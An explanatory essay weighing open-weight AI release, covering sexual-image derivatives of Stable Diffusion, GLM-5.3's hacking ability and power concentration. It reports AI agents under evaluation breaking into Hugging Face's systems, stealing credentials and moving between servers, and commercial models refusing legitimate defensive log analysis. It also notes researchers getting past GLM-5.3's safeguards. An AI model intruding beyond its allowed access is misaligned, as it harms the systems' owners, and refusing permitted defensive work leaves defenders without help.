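Stable Diffusion 2.0 shows that a precaution can still have an effect after the first release. Stability AI filtered sexual images out of the training data for this version, which it published in November 2022. Kamachee and colleagues counted 37,075 derivatives of version 1 tagged as sexual on Civitai, but only 186 of version 2. These counts exaggerate the filter's effect because people made far fewer derivatives of version 2 overall. Version 1 had 49 sexual derivatives for every 100 others, while version 2 had 20, a fall of about 60%.

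People who wanted sexual images could keep using version 1, and one Reddit user said the newer version had been abandoned for this reason. The filter therefore probably prevented little abuse, though it might have prevented much more if Stability AI had used it for the first version. Stability AI then seems to have resumed training on sexual images for its next model, SDXL, which had 69 sexual derivatives for every 100 others.

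Kamachee and colleagues also studied ten popular open-weight video models. Two of them, Alibaba's Wan 2 and Stable Video Diffusion, accounted for 86% of the search results in three Reddit forums for sexual content. So a few companies' decisions affect much of what people make, but it isn't clear what users would have done without those two models. On Civitai, Wan 2 accounted for 91% of the harmless videos and 94% of the sexual ones, so people may have chosen it mainly because it was good at making videos. The researchers couldn't count non-consensual videos directly, so they used sexual content in general as a substitute.

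They call the futility claim the "cat-out-of-the-bag" argument and compare it to saying that nobody should bother to fight piracy. Research they cite found that removing links to pirated material from search results increased legal sales by 11% to 14%, although determined people could still find it. Many of those who make abusive images are teenagers with little skill, so a small obstacle may deter them. The piracy comparison supports removing models from popular sites better than it supports withholding them, because the pirated material was already available.

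Keeping a model closed doesn't guarantee safety either. In January 2026, people used Grok, a closed model, to make 7,751 sexualised images in one hour. A company that runs its own model can prevent such abuse, but only if it chooses to. Kamachee and colleagues, who include EleutherAI's Stella Biderman, don't think open-weight models do more harm than good overall. They want developers to filter training data and test what people could do with a model after altering it. None of the ten video developers had reported running such a test.

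### GLM-5.3 and cyberattacks

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could build sophisticated cyberattacks on its own, and gave access only to selected defenders. By June, some people thought limiting access was pointless. Uren (2026) reported in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that the cybersecurity agencies of the United States and four close allies no longer thought it possible to keep such abilities away from malicious people.

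They were right that restriction wouldn't last. Z.ai had published GLM-5.3 by early September. *GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026) describes one set of tests in which the model built working attacks in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. But the delay of about five months was useful. Anthropic's partners used it to find more than 10,000 flaws in important software, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). Users are protected only once they install a fix, and the programmer jyn, in *a year to fix security*, considers getting fixes installed the hard part.

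Z.ai also held back GLM-5.3 for a short time. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that the company tested the model's safety before publishing the weights. At first, Z.ai gave it only to selected security partners, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Fasano and colleagues still got past the published model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests, using simple techniques that failed against Anthropic's protected models. They concluded that GLM-5.3 significantly increased what malicious people could do, though they acknowledged that defenders could use it too.

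Anthropic sells closed models, so it benefits when people distrust open ones. jyn made the same point but still thought the company was right. There is less evidence of actual damage. Nathan Lambert, who writes in defence of open models, pointed out on 6 October that nobody had publicly linked a serious attack to GLM-5.3 in the month or more since its release. By the end of the month, after a wave of critical software flaws, Lambert (2026) was asking in the title of an essay, *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*

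Neither observation is conclusive. The wave consisted of newly disclosed flaws, many of which defenders may have found. Victims often can't tell which model an attacker used, so a lack of confirmed attacks is only weak evidence of safety.

Criminals also misuse closed models. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations in seven areas, including hacking and fraud, that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It covers only the cases that Anthropic detected, but the risk of detection may discourage other criminals. Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that attackers who used closed models risked exposing their methods and targets, and that a capable open model freed them from this worry. If so, an open model can add to the danger even when it is no more capable than the closed ones, because the privacy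 that hobbyists value also protects attackers.

### When Hugging Face needed an open model

Over a weekend in July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face's internal systems. They got in through a malicious dataset, stole login credentials and moved between groups of servers. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), Hugging Face reported that it had found no sign of tampering with the public models and didn't yet know who was behind the attack. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the agents were its own models, which it had been evaluating.

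Hugging Face had to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions to find out what the agents had done. It first tried leading commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because the records were full of real attack commands. It then ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines and finished the analysis in hours instead of the usual days. None of the stolen credentials left its systems during the analysis.

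This is good evidence that open weights can help defenders, but some people have concluded too much from it. *When guardrails go wrong*, a column, presents the case as a clear example of open models making cyber defence easier. Hugging Face itself wrote that the episode was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". Its report names Z.ai's own version of GLM-5.2, so the case doesn't show that defenders need volunteers' uncensored models. Hugging Face also depends on open models for its business, and few organisations have its expertise. When a reader asked whether smaller organisations could do the same, another replied that four small AI computers would be enough.

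Companies can offer vetted defenders fewer restrictions without publishing any weights. OpenAI later added Hugging Face to such a programme, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. This access might have prevented the refusals, but using it would have meant sending records of the break-in to OpenAI, whose agents were responsible.

Attackers can run open models too, so one successful defence doesn't show which side gains more. ChinaTalk's interview with Saxe, *Cyber apocalypse now*, covers why AI has so far favoured defenders and how governments could turn open-weight models into powerful cyber weapons.

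### Research, privacy and scrutiny

Many benefits of open models are more everyday. A hospital can adapt one to its own records without sending them to an outside company. Researchers can repeat an experiment on an open model years later, which may be impossible with a closed model because companies regularly retire them. Kapoor and colleagues also mention studies that need a model without safety filters, such as simulations of how people behave online, including how they insult each other. This is a legitimate use for an uncensored model, but it doesn't require the most capable model available.

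Outsiders can also look for faults that the developer missed or chose not to disclose, but someone has to do the work, and unpublished training data limits what they can find.

A choice of models also makes society less dependent on any one of them. If thousands of applications rely on the same model, they may all fail in the same way, much as flaws in a few chip designs once affected computers everywhere. But this argument supports variety, which openness doesn't guarantee. More than 150,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen could share a fault from the original.

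Seger and colleagues think developers could provide some of these benefits without publishing weights, by giving outside auditors special access or paying people who report problems. When OpenAI offered prizes for reports about ChatGPT, it received more than 1,500 submissions, but few described anything its own testers hadn't already noticed. Special access also lets a company choose its critics and what they may examine, so it is a better substitute for routine testing than for independent research.

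### Concentrated power

According to *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk* (2026), Elizabeth Seger, who had led the 2023 case for caution, said in October 2026 that the clearest reason to have open models was to stop a few organisations from gaining too much power. This is compatible with thinking that a few models are too dangerous to publish, as she had argued earlier.

The company behind a closed model decides alone what the model will do for everyone who uses it. As more people get their information through such models, this becomes a form of political power. The Oversight Board's tests, in which commercial models refused to write some political satire, suggest how that power might work. Anyone with an open model can set different rules for it, and no company or government can take away a critic's copy.

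Seger and colleagues argued in 2023 that openness spreads some kinds of power better than others. It helps most by letting more people develop AI, although training a leading model still costs far more than volunteers can afford. It also helps more people use AI and profit from it. It does least to give the public a say in how companies and governments use AI, so the researchers suggest regulation and citizens' assemblies for that purpose.

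Stability AI's chief executive, Emad Mostaque, defended the release of Stable Diffusion by saying he trusted the community more than a "centralized, unelected entity". But his own company was also unelected, and the women whose pictures people later turned into pornography had no say in its decision. Although publishing a model gives more people control over it, a few people may still decide whether to publish it.

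How much an open release reduces the power of large AI companies also depends on what else is available. When only a few companies had capable language models, an open alternative did a lot to reduce their power. Several companies now publish models that are a few months behind the best closed ones, so one more adds less. Concern about concentrated power is still a strong argument against a general ban on open weights, which would remove all the alternatives at once. It provides almost no support for publishing a tool with a narrow abusive purpose, such as an add-on for making fake nude images of a particular actress, which harms her without reducing any company's power.

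### Which harms favour restriction?

The case for holding back a model is strongest when it could help someone make biological weapons. Kapoor and colleagues cite two studies from 2024 in which language models gave people little help beyond what was already on the internet, but today's models are far more capable. A single successful attack could kill a huge number of people, so nobody should wait for evidence from real attacks. Restriction may also sacrifice little, since O'Brien and colleagues removed much of the relevant knowledge from their models without noticeably weakening them in other areas.

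The risk of sexual images of real people and of children is also a reason for restriction, but mainly of specialised tools. Victims can do little to protect themselves, and withholding an add-on made for abuse sacrifices few benefits. If the add-on depicts someone who isn't famous, there may be no other copy to replace it. General image generators have many good uses, so filtering their training data before the first release makes more sense than never publishing them.

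A model that is much better at hacking than anything already available is worth holding back for a few months while defenders use it to find and fix flaws. Once attackers have an equally capable model, further restriction mostly hurts defenders, particularly small organisations that can't get special access from a company.

Holding back a release does less to prevent propaganda and fraudulent emails. Governments and criminal gangs can pay people to write them, and email filters can catch a fraudulent message whether a person or a model wrote it. A model that refused everything useful to a propagandist would also be useless to many honest campaigners. Fake public comments are harder to defend against, but models several years old can already produce them.

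Even the first volunteer to remove the refusals from a powerful new model may have little influence on these harms. If someone else would do it a week later, holding back would prevent about two of the 100 frauds in the invented example and delay legitimate users' access by only a week.
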